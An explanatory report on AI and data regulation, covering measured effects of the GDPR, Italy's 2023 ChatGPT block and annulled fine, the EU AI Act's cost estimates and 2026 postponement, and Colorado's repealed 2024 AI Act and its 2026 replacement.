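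Developers cannot tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a fall in launches can remove useful apps as well as the many that would have had hardly any users. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total, which suggests that this happened. Janßen and colleagues put these results into a model of how users choose apps and how developers decide to launch them, and estimated that consumer surplus, the value people get from apps beyond what they pay, would be 32% lower in the long run.

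The study has no comparison group. The GDPR applies to any app with European users, wherever it comes from, so Janßen and colleagues had difficulty finding unaffected apps and relied on the timing. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that Google was clearing out its store at the same time. Google had announced a minimum technical standard for apps in December 2017 and then removed those that did not meet it. The number of apps began to fall sharply more than a month before the GDPR applied. Apple's store, whose apps were subject to the same law, lost about a tenth of its apps in the following quarters, but it had already been shrinking at a similar rate.

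This is a strong objection to the figure of one third. But some of the losses were real. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The 32% estimate is less certain than the survey results because it depends on how much of the fall in new apps the GDPR caused. Google had also tightened its review of apps and changed its search results, which may explain part of the fall.

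### Web suppliers and the cost of data

Most websites use outside suppliers for things like advertising and visitor statistics. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, followed more than 27,000 leading websites and found that their use of such suppliers for EU residents fell by 15% in the week after the GDPR took effect. Websites that cut suppliers tended to keep the largest ones, so market concentration rose by 17%, mostly among suppliers that use personal data. The GDPR initially increased the share of the largest data companies, which many people had hoped it would restrain. The fall in the use of suppliers was temporary, according to Janßen and colleagues.

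The best evidence on ordinary companies comes from Demirer and colleagues, who obtained records from a large cloud-computing provider for 2015 to 2021. They compared EU companies with similar American ones in the same industries, excluding multinationals. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the EU companies stored about 26% less data and used about 15% less computing than the American ones.

To turn this into a cost, they modelled how companies combine data and computing, which cannot easily substitute for each other. They estimated that a 10% rise in the price of data relative to computing lowers the ratio of data to computing by only 3–4%, so a large drop in that ratio implies a large rise in the effective price of data. They put that rise at 22% on average, with 28% for software companies and 15% for manufacturers. Larger companies had smaller increases.

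The effect on total costs was much smaller because data make up a small share of companies' costs. Variable production costs rose by about 0.6% in software, 0.2% in services and 0.1% in manufacturing. Across all EU companies in these industries, the increase totals €18.1 billion a year. This figure excludes fixed costs and any loss of innovation, so it does not contradict the fall in venture capital deals. A law that adds little to an established manufacturer's costs can still discourage investment in new data companies.

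None of these studies estimates the value of the privacy that the law protected. Some of the effects counted as costs were also aims of the law. A company that stores 26% less data, for example, has less to lose in a breach. Janßen and colleagues found that apps became less intrusive, although this partly continued an earlier trend. The studies can therefore show that the GDPR was expensive for some companies, but not whether it was worthwhile overall.

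### The block on ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when it had no office in the EU. On 20 March 2023 a fault allowed some users to see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an emergency order that temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante objected mainly that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models, and also that nothing kept young children from using the service. OpenAI responded by shutting off access from Italy.

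On 11 April the Garante suspended the ban and ordered OpenAI to make several changes, including running an information campaign in the Italian media, according to the judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026), which later heard OpenAI's challenge. OpenAI published more about its use of personal data in training, gave Europeans a form to object to that use, and added an age check for Italian users. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, after an absence of about four weeks.

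OpenAI made these changes quickly, and they probably cost it little compared with losing a national market. This raises the question of whether the Garante could have obtained them without a block. In *The lessons learned from Italy's ban of ChatGPT*, the legal scholars Pollicino and De Gregorio single out the measure's proportionality and the lack of European coordination as questions the case left open. The same GDPR applied in every member state, but only Italy had blocked the service.

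### Italian programmers during the block

Italy's sudden loss of ChatGPT gave economists an unusual chance to measure its effects. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) collected the public activity of over 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared users in Italy with users in Austria, France and Spain from Monday to Thursday in the week before the block and the week after.

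Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant change in overall output, except that Italian users became less likely to close issues (reports of bugs or requests for changes). The chance that a user closed one on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points, from an average of about 1.4%. Less experienced programmers did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the block, and project owners accepted more of their code. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes, which they found hard to spot, but could not rule out that ChatGPT had simply distracted them.

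*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), an earlier version of the research, gives a very different impression. It reported that the output of Italian developers fell by around 50% for two days, but this figure covered only releases of finished software by users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile. Their chance of making a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, against an average of 2.4%, while their total activity did not change. The 2024 paper supersedes this version and covers more than four times as many users, so the 50% figure is not a sound estimate of the block's effect.

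Many Italians also looked for ways around the block. On the first working day, Google searches about virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 percentage points on Google's normalised scale. Over that week, use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network for anonymous browsing, was about 9% higher than it would otherwise have been. Other AI tools, such as GitHub's Copilot, remained available.

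The study therefore measures what happened when programmers lost easy access to one product for a few days. It cannot show how much harm a long and effective block would have done. The ChatGPT of early 2023 was also much weaker than today's models, so an equally brief block now might do considerably more damage.

### The fine and its annulment

The Garante continued its investigation after ChatGPT returned. It opened formal proceedings in January 2024 and fined OpenAI €15 million that November. It found that OpenAI had failed to report the March 2023 breach to the Garante, had not identified a legal basis before training its models on personal data, had told users too little and had failed to check their ages. It also found that OpenAI had not carried out the information campaign ordered in 2023, and ordered a new six-month campaign.

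The Tribunale di Roma annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 because the wrong authority had made it. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with an establishment in the EU deals mainly with the regulator of that country, which consults the others. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary, and on 15 February 2024, less than three weeks after the Garante opened its proceedings, the Irish regulator told OpenAI that it now qualified for this arrangement. The Garante sent the continuing violations to Ireland but argued that it could still punish those completed before that date. The court ruled instead that the case belonged to the regulator with authority when the final decision was made, and that dividing a case by type of violation would spread it among several regulators.

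The court did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), by lawyers at the firm ADVANT Nctm, nevertheless describes the practical result as a defeat on the merits for the Garante. The fine had been the only final GDPR enforcement action on generative AI in Europe, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Three years after the block, no final decision was in force on whether OpenAI had been entitled to train on Europeans' data.

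Coordination had its own drawback here. The one-stop shop spares companies from answering to every national regulator, but a case can pass to a new regulator when a company opens an office, and that regulator may take years to decide it. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* calls this a structural weakness. Italy, acting alone, obtained changes within a month, but its fine was overturned.

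### Products that came late

Several companies have held AI products back from Europe. Google left the EU out when it opened its Bard chatbot to most of the world in May 2023. Ireland's data protection regulator said in June that Google had not yet given it the privacy assessment it wanted, and Google postponed the EU launch. Bard launched there in July with more information and controls for users. The GDPR was the law at issue, and the regulator clearly thought the delay was justified.

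In June 2024 Meta paused its plan to train AI on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts after the same regulator asked it to. Meta said that the plan complied with European law and that it could not launch its AI assistant in Europe without the data. Meta launched the assistant in the EU in March 2025, with fewer features than in the United States.

Apple blamed a different law, the Digital Markets Act, when it announced in June 2024 that it would withhold Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features, in the EU. It said the act, an EU competition law for large platforms, might force it to weaken users' privacy and security. Margrethe Vestager, the European Commission's competition chief, rejected this explanation and saw the decision as evidence that Apple was avoiding competition. The features came to European iPhones in spring 2025, about five months after they reached American iPhones.

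These delays lasted months rather than years, and none resulted from a law on frontier models. Companies also have a reason to blame a law they want changed. The two privacy cases are better evidence of a real legal obstacle than Apple's case is, because in both, a regulator had asked for more information or a pause.

### From millions of companies to a handful

The GDPR affects more than 20 million companies, according to Demirer and colleagues, and most of them do not specialise in data or law. A frontier AI law typically applies to a few companies with large legal departments. Larger companies had smaller cost increases under the GDPR, so applying those percentage increases to frontier developers would probably overstate their burden. The GDPR is a closer comparison for the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, which also apply to many ordinary companies.

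Investors' reaction to the GDPR may be a better guide to the effects of a frontier AI law. Frontier developers need a lot of capital, much of it from abroad, and a vague law could make foreign investors nervous even if it required little paperwork. A frontier law could also increase market concentration, as the GDPR did. If it made developers legally responsible for the smaller companies that supply or adapt their models, developers might keep only the largest of them, as websites did under the GDPR.

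The GDPR is weaker evidence about premature rules. European countries had data protection laws and regulators long before 2018, and companies had two years to prepare. The GDPR's vagueness resembles the problem of a law that comes before its technical standards, but lawmakers were already familiar with what they were regulating.

The GDPR replaced a directive that each member state had written into national law in its own way, so the fall in investment is the measured effect of a strict common rule rather than of fragmented rules. None of the studies estimates what 28 separate strict rules would have cost. The INFORMS paper does mention that national authorities may still enforce the GDPR differently, and that this uncertainty may have put investors off. Italy's block is an example of such a difference in enforcement.

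Jia and colleagues conclude that their results favour coordination, and they compare the countries' situation to a prisoner's dilemma. If investors leave strict countries for lenient ones, each country has a reason to keep its own rules weak, even if all would be better off under a strict common rule. A common rule would remove the advantage of being lenient, but only if the countries that attract the investment join.

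## The EU AI Act and its postponement

Like the GDPR, the EU's AI Act is a single regulation that applies in every member state. It came into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties start in stages. One set of rules covers particular uses of AI, however small the program, and another covers general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. The two sets overlap very little. In 2026 the EU postponed most of the rules on high-risk uses but left the duties on models in place.

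### Rules for uses and rules for models

The rules on uses depend on risk. According to the European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, the Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and the mass collection of facial images from the internet to build recognition databases. It leaves most other AI systems largely alone. High-risk systems fall between these two groups. They are either systems for listed sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications, marking exams or scoring people for credit, or safety components of products that EU safety law already covers, such as surgical robots.

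A company that wants to sell a high-risk system has to manage its risks, check its training data, keep records, explain the system to users, make human oversight possible, and test for accuracy and robustness. It also needs a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for doing all this consistently. Before going on sale, the system must pass a conformity assessment. Many companies can do the assessment themselves, but others need a notified body, an independent certifier that a member state has approved. National authorities enforce most of these rules.

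The rules on models apply to far fewer companies. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", the upper tier, must also test those models, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. The AI Office, part of the Commission, enforces these duties. A provider must notify the Office within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach 10^25 FLOP of training compute, according to the Act's preamble (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 112*).

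Crossing that threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a provider can contest this by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no such risk. The European Commission can also put a model below the threshold in the upper tier, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. This flexibility makes a badly chosen threshold less harmful, but leaves companies near it less certain of their duties.

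### How chatbots changed the Act

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI by its intended use, which suits a program with one job but leaves no obvious category for a chatbot that can both write a poem and rank job applicants. The EU's legislators were still working on the text when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The European Parliament's position of June 2023 added duties for the underlying models. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead. The compromise of December 2023 made the duties binding but kept them short, and left the details to a code of practice.

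Independent experts drafted this Code of Practice. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late but three weeks before the duties began. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety chapter, which applies only to the upper tier, each company has to write a safety framework, decide in advance what level of risk would be unacceptable, test its models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control, and report to the AI Office. Several frontier companies were already doing much of this voluntarily.

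The code has less legal force than its importance suggests. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, says that such codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of compliance, although companies can rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. A company that declines to sign, as Meta did, has the same duties under the Act but must show compliance another way. Most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission. Experts can also revise a code without reopening the statute, which reduces the risk that the rules become outdated.

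### From late standards to new dates

The high-risk rules relied on technical standards for their details. A company that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply, which is much safer than relying on its own interpretation of the rules. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to finish the standards by April 2025, but they were still working on them in September 2026.

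National governments were late too, and many of the national bodies needed to enforce the Act were not ready. Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, considers this delay more serious than the delay in standards. The Act cannot apply properly without enforcement bodies, but it can legally apply before the standards exist, because they are voluntary and a company can prove compliance without them.

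The Commission had received warnings of both problems five years earlier. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo et al., 2021), which the Commission had ordered, reported that qualified notified bodies were in "extremely short supply" and that experts expected AI standards to take several years. The legislators nevertheless chose August 2026 as the start for most high-risk rules, only two years after the Act came into force.

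On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's high-risk rules as part of a package to simplify EU digital law. The rules would start some months after the Commission confirmed that standards and guidance were available, with final deadlines in December 2027 and August 2028. *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (Armangau, 2025) reports that experts and members of the European Parliament regretted the retreat from a law that the EU had adopted only a year before. Unless legislators passed the proposal by 2 August 2026, the original rules would take effect, and companies would have to follow requirements that were widely expected to change.

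The European Parliament adopted its amendments in March 2026. Parliament and the Council had expected to agree in late April, but they disagreed about AI in products that other safety laws already cover, and did not reach a deal until May. Parliament approved the text on 16 June (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the Council followed on 29 June. The regulation came into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline, and replaced the conditional start with fixed dates.

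| Rules | Original start | Start after the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's powers to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems on the list of sensitive uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

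Fixed dates are easier for companies to plan around, but like the original dates, they rely on the standards being finished in time. If the standards are not ready by December 2027, the EU will again have to choose between applying the rules without them and postponing the rules.

Some systems will escape the rules for much longer than sixteen months. Under the European Parliament and Council's text, a company that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the rules start can keep selling that type and model without meeting them, as long as its design does not change significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate final deadline. The original Act had a similar grace period, but the later start date gives companies more time to qualify for it. A company could put a hiring tool on the market in November 2027 and sell it unchanged for years.

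### Powers over frontier models

Duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not punish anyone for ignoring them until 2 August 2026 (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). It can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing and order a company to reduce a risk. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion.

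The European Commission planned to begin gently, describing technical discussions with companies as its "first tool of choice" for assessing compliance after August. The AI Office had been holding such discussions since 2025. A company may therefore change how it tests a model after a private conversation that neither side announces, so outsiders will find it hard to judge the effect of the rules, and the number of fines will be a poor measure of it.

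The EU's Digital Services Act suggests how formal enforcement of the AI Act might develop. Its duties on the largest online platforms began in August 2023. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, but that none of these cases led to a fine in the first year. If the AI Office works at the same speed, its first fine is unlikely before the second half of 2027.

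The Commission has already used the Digital Services Act against harm from generative AI. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into X over the Grok chatbot, after manipulated sexual images and possible child sexual abuse material appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The AI Act's own ban on systems that generate such material is due to start on 2 December 2026. The ban is fairly narrow and addresses a harm that people had already seen, so it lacks the usual weaknesses of an early rule.

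### Where the €29,277 comes from

Renda and colleagues also produced the best-known estimates of the Act's cost. They imagined an average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop, listed the tasks that five requirements would create, and estimated how long each task would take. The requirements came from a 2020 Commission policy paper rather than the Act itself.

The tasks added up to 343 hours of work a year, or €10,977 at €32 an hour. Renda and colleagues added €12,800 for a fifth of an employee's time, €5,000 for security testing and €500 for other purchases. The total was €29,277 a year, about 17% of the cost of developing the system. Human oversight and robustness made up nearly two-thirds of the total.

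Most of the experts at a workshop for the study thought €32 an hour was too little for AI specialists. Doubling the rate would raise the total to about €40,000. The estimate also leaves out lawyers, consultants and the sales a company loses while waiting for certification. But it includes work that a careful company would do anyway, such as checking that its system is accurate. Renda and colleagues expected this existing work, together with growing experience, to reduce the cost by about 36% by 2025.

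Certification would cost extra. An outside examination of one system would cost an estimated €16,800 to €23,000. A company of 100 people with no quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and certify its first product, plus €71,400 a year to maintain the system. For a small company entering the market, the total could be about ten times the widely quoted €29,277. A company with several products can spread the cost over all of them, so the burden is heaviest on small newcomers, much as the GDPR raised costs more for smaller companies.

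None of these figures helps to estimate the cost of the rules on frontier models. Applying the 17% to a model that costs €500 million to train would give €85 million a year, for tasks that Renda and colleagues measured in hours. Testing a frontier model for severe risks is more expensive than the paperwork for a hiring tool, but nobody can work out from this study how much more.

### The dispute over €31 billion

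In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a US think tank, published much more alarming estimates. Mueller estimated in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. A small or medium-sized company with a high-risk product could pay up to €400,000. Mueller started from the study by Renda and colleagues.

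CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the study, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021). It inferred that Mueller had multiplied the highest forecast of AI investment in the EU by 17%. This calculation matches Mueller's figures closely but not exactly. The forecast for 2021 to 2025 comes to about €182 billion, and 17.22% of that is €31.3 billion. For 2025 alone, the same method gives €11.4 billion, while Mueller reported €10.9 billion.

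CEPS made two main corrections to Mueller's estimate. First, most of the duties apply only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be 10% of the total. That reduces €31.3 billion to €3.1 billion. Second, companies already do some of the required work, and subtracting this leaves €2.4 billion. Adding the study's €2.0 billion estimate for certification gives a total of €4.4 billion, about a seventh of Mueller's figure.

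Mueller had already defended the estimate by saying that it included the cost of quality management systems, which the Commission had left out. Commission staff said that most companies making AI already had these systems, so including their cost would be misleading. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports this exchange and Mueller's view that the debate depends on what fraction of AI systems the Act treats as high-risk.

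Mueller is right that the share of AI systems that are high-risk matters a great deal, because the total cost rises in proportion to it. The Commission expected a share between 5% and 15%, which would put the five-year cost between €2.2 billion and €6.6 billion. Mueller argued that more than a third of the economy, by value, lies in high-risk sectors. Even if 35% of AI systems were high-risk, the study's method would give about €15 billion, half of what Mueller claimed. The Act also regulates specific uses rather than whole sectors, so in education it covers a system that decides who gets into a school but not one that orders the textbooks.

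The €400,000 figure has a better basis. CEPS suspected that Mueller had added the upper estimate for a new quality management system, €330,000, to the €71,400 for a year's maintenance. Some small companies could face such a bill. In Mueller's example, a company with a turnover of €10 million and a profit of about €1 million would lose 40% of its profit. But most of this is a one-off cost, and in later years maintenance would take about 7% of profit.

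The study's own total may also be too low. Renda and colleagues calculated each year's number of systems from that year's investment, so a system that a company built in 2021 is not counted in the total for 2022. Yet they described the €29,277 as an annual cost. If companies have to pay it every year that they sell a system, the true total would be higher than €4.4 billion.

Politicians and the press kept using the larger figures. A paper on the website of Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, repeated the figure of a 40% fall in profits. Years later, The Parliament Magazine put Mueller's total in the headline *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. Both totals were forecasts for 2021 to 2025, but no high-risk duty applied in those years. Neither forecast measured what companies did spend on preparing.

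### What the delay saves

The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) estimates that the Commission's simplification package could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The estimate also covers changes to data, privacy and cybersecurity law, so the share that comes from changes to the AI Act is unknown. The Commission plans to adopt a wider review of the cumulative effect of EU digital laws in early 2027, according to the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*.

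Most of the benefit of a delay is temporary. By the study's figures, a company that had done nothing to prepare would save sixteen months of compliance costs, or about €39,000 per system, and then pay in full from December 2027. Companies that had prepared on time save much less. A company that hired staff and built a quality management system for August 2026 cannot get that money back, and it has to compete until late 2027 with companies that spent nothing. It may also have to redo some work if the final standards differ from what it expected. The next time the EU sets a deadline, companies will have a reason to wait and see whether it holds.

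### Two complaints about the delay

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the postponement only gave Brussels more time and that the Act's main faults are in its design. The same standards are supposed to work in healthcare, policing and education, so they may be too general to be useful in any of them. Companies whose products fall under several laws need certifiers competent in all of them, and there are few. Regulatory sandboxes protect companies from fines if they follow the agreed plan in good faith, but not from liability for harm, so companies have little reason to volunteer.

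The complaint about standards is persuasive, because more time will not make a single standard suit very different uses. Raposo's criticism of the 10^25 FLOP threshold is weaker. Only a few frontier developers can tell with confidence whether a model exceeds the threshold, but almost no other companies need to know.

Besides moving dates, the 2026 changes let certifiers apply once for approval under several laws and let existing product certifiers assess high-risk AI for 18 months under certain conditions. That permission ends in January 2028, about six months before the rules for regulated products start, so the EU will still need more fully approved certifiers by then. The changes also moved AI in machinery out of the Act's main high-risk rules and into machinery law.

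AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, a joint analysis by several European campaign groups, objects that the changes went too far. Employers, schools, police forces and migration authorities already use AI, and the people affected will wait longer for risk management, human oversight and documentation. Companies that classify their own systems as not high-risk will also have to put less information in a public database, which will make mistakes harder to spot. Data protection law and the Act's bans still give the people affected some protection in the meantime. Any assessment of the delay should weigh the compliance costs it saves against the harm that the duties would have prevented, but the EU published no estimate of that harm.

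The campaign groups also worry about the precedent. If the EU reopens a law before its main duties apply, powerful companies can treat the period before then as a second chance to weaken it. Setting a date too early therefore has a political downside for supporters of regulation. Raposo, who thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, points out that companies will face the same uncertainty for longer.

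### Which rules were premature

The Act's rules for high-risk systems were premature because they were due to start before the technical standards and national regulators were in place. Regulation 2026/1744 cites these reasons for the delay and states that keeping the original date risked a significant increase in costs. There is much less evidence that legislators acted before they understood the harms. They kept most of the high-risk duties, and would have had little reason to do so if they had come to doubt that a biased hiring tool can hurt people. Setting a later start date in the original Act, or making the date depend on the standards being ready, would have avoided much of the trouble.

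Coordination was also a problem under a common EU law. The Act relied on 27 governments to set up the authorities to enforce it, and many were late. The rules on general-purpose models, by contrast, have a single enforcer. In 2026 the EU extended that approach by giving the AI Office sole authority over many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and over AI in the largest online platforms and search engines.

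The postponement is weak evidence against the rules on general-purpose models. The EU did not delay those rules, even though their details arrived just before they applied. Critics can still argue that legislators chose the compute threshold with too little evidence, barely a year after ChatGPT appeared. But the duties on documentation, testing and incident reporting produce some of the missing evidence. The regulator's readiness is less certain. Regulation 2026/1744 calls on the Commission to give the AI Office enough permanent staff with technical expertise.

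## Colorado's AI Act, repealed before it applied

In May 2024 Colorado passed a law on the use of AI in important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or a home. The law resembled the EU's high-risk rules far more than a law on frontier models, but it is the usual example in arguments against state AI laws. The Trump administration was still singling it out in a July 2026 proposal, two months after Colorado had voted to replace it (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

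The legislature replaced the law before anyone enforced it. Its history can show the costs of passing and then abandoning a law, but not how much discrimination the law would have prevented or what companies would have paid to comply.

### What the 2024 Act required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) mainly covered AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about someone in education, employment, lending, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. Its main target was "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful treatment or impact that disfavours people because of their race, sex, age, disability or another protected characteristic. Because the definition included impact, it could cover a hiring program that rejected more women than men even if nobody had designed it to.

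Both the developer of a system and the "deployer", the business that used it, had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination. The developer also had to tell deployers about the system's training data and limitations, and how it had been tested for bias. If the developer learned that its system had probably discriminated, it had 90 days to tell the state's attorney general.

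Deployers had more duties, including running a risk management programme and completing an impact assessment every year and after any substantial change to the system. They had to tell people before using AI to decide anything about them. Anyone who received an unfavourable decision could learn the main reasons, correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Under certain conditions, deployers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from the programme and the assessments, but they still had to give notice and allow appeals.

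Only the attorney general could enforce the Act. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Final Fiscal Note* (2024), a nonpartisan estimate of the Act's effect on public budgets, gives a maximum penalty of $20,000 per violation. It also describes a documentation duty for developers of general-purpose models, but the signed Act contains no such duty. A company that offered a chatbot had to disclose that it was AI, unless this was obvious. Otherwise, the Act mostly did not regulate chatbots until someone used one for a consequential decision, for example to rank job applicants.

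### Signed "with reservations"

The bill passed four weeks after it was introduced, and Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill* notes that it passed on the last day of the session. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Governor Jared Polis to veto it, complaining that legislators had rushed and that nobody had first identified the gaps in existing law.

Polis signed the bill on 17 May 2024 "with reservations". He objected to its "complex compliance regime" and urged legislators to improve it significantly before it was due to take effect in February 2026. He also hoped the bill would further a national conversation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). A week later, a group of business associations told him in AFSA's *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024) that legislators had left most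 of their concerns unaddressed.

When a governor signs a law but asks for a different one, companies have a good reason to put off complying. The law's start date also becomes a deadline for renegotiating it, and Colorado had to postpone that deadline once.

The first bill to amend the Act died in committee on 5 May 2025 (Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25-318 Fiscal Note* (2025)). Legislators then considered at least four AI bills in a special session that August. One would have limited the Act to decisions on employment and public safety, exempted businesses with fewer than 250 employees and postponed the duties to August 2027. A House committee rejected it on 21 August (Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 25B-1009 Fiscal Note* (2025), final version), and a Senate committee rejected a full repeal the same day.

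Senator Robert Rodriguez, a lead sponsor of the 2024 Act, proposed replacing it with a law based on disclosure. The legislature could agree only on a delay, and the cut-down bill that Polis signed on 28 August 2025 moved the Act's start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026, according to the final version of Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004 Fiscal Note* (2025).

### The suit by xAI and the Justice Department

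On 9 April 2026 xAI, the developer of Grok, sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, in federal court, arguing that the Act violated the US Constitution. The US Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* says this appears to be the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since an executive order of December 2025, which created a task force for such litigation.

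The Justice Department argued that the Act denied people equal protection of the law by making companies prevent unintentional differences in outcome between groups and by exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. The Act did cover unlawful "impact", and it did not count using AI to widen a pool of applicants for the sake of diversity as discrimination. The argument about unintentional differences could have consequences well beyond AI, because federal employment law has long allowed claims over unintended impact.

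No court ruled on these arguments before the legislature acted. On the day the Justice Department joined the lawsuit, Weiser agreed not to enforce the Act. The judge approved the agreement within hours and suspended the deadlines in the case, according to Cole in *Trump's DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law*. Proskauer nevertheless advised employers to keep preparing for 30 June.

### What replaced the Act

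Legislators introduced a replacement bill on 1 May 2026, and Polis signed it on 14 May. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports that the bill had broad support from both parties. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision, and most of its duties concern telling people about the decision after it is made.

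| Subject | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | No new duty; existing discrimination law applies |
| Checking systems | Risk programme, yearly impact assessment and review | No such duty; companies keep records for three years |
| Notice before a decision | Directly to the person where possible | A prominent public notice is enough |
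| After an unfavourable decision | Main reasons, data used, correction and appeal | Description of the decision and the system's role within 30 days; correction and human review on request |
| Human review | Where technically feasible | Where "commercially reasonable" |
| Discovery of discrimination | Report to the attorney general within 90 days | No duty to report |
| Chatbots | Disclosure that they are AI, unless obvious | No such duty |
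| Fixing a violation | A defence for companies that find and fix it themselves and follow a recognised risk framework | Usually 60 days to fix it after a warning, until 2030 |
| Start | 1 February 2026, later 30 June 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The most important loss is the duty to look for discrimination. Suppose a hiring program accepts 30% of men and 20% of equally qualified women. Under the 2026 Act, each rejected woman can learn that the employer used the program and can ask a person to reconsider her application. But she knows only her own result, so she cannot see the gap between men and women. The 2024 Act would have required the employer to look for that gap every year and report any discrimination it found. Discrimination is still illegal under other laws, but victims have to discover it before they can use those laws.

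The new Act is stricter in a few respects. The human reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, and must not simply defer to the system. Developers and deployers cannot use contracts to pass on liability for their own discrimination. Holland & Knight (2026) therefore advises companies to review their contracts with AI suppliers immediately. But the Act has wider exceptions for health-care organisations, and it no longer covers legal services.

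The new Act replaces the old one only on 1 January 2027, and no clause moves the old Act's start date of 30 June 2026. On a literal reading, the old duties may have been law for the second half of 2026, but they had no force in practice because only the attorney general could enforce them and he had agreed not to. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported in October that enforcement was still suspended and that xAI's suit was continuing. The court may soon have little left to decide, since the new Act contains neither of the provisions that the Justice Department challenged.

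Colorado may also be repeating a mistake on a smaller scale, because companies could receive the final rules with almost no time to act on them. The attorney general must adopt rules on the new disclosures and on people's rights by 1 January 2027, the day the duties start, and scheduled a public hearing for 26 October 2026. The attorney general does not have to adopt rules on the meaning of "materially influence", which determines who must comply. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, enough for 0.4 of a full-time job.

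### Estimates from zero to $6.4 million

Colorado's agencies could not agree on what the 2024 Act would cost them. The legislature's analysts estimated that no new funding was needed. They assumed that the Act did not clearly apply to any existing state system, because most of those systems follow human-written rules and do not use AI.

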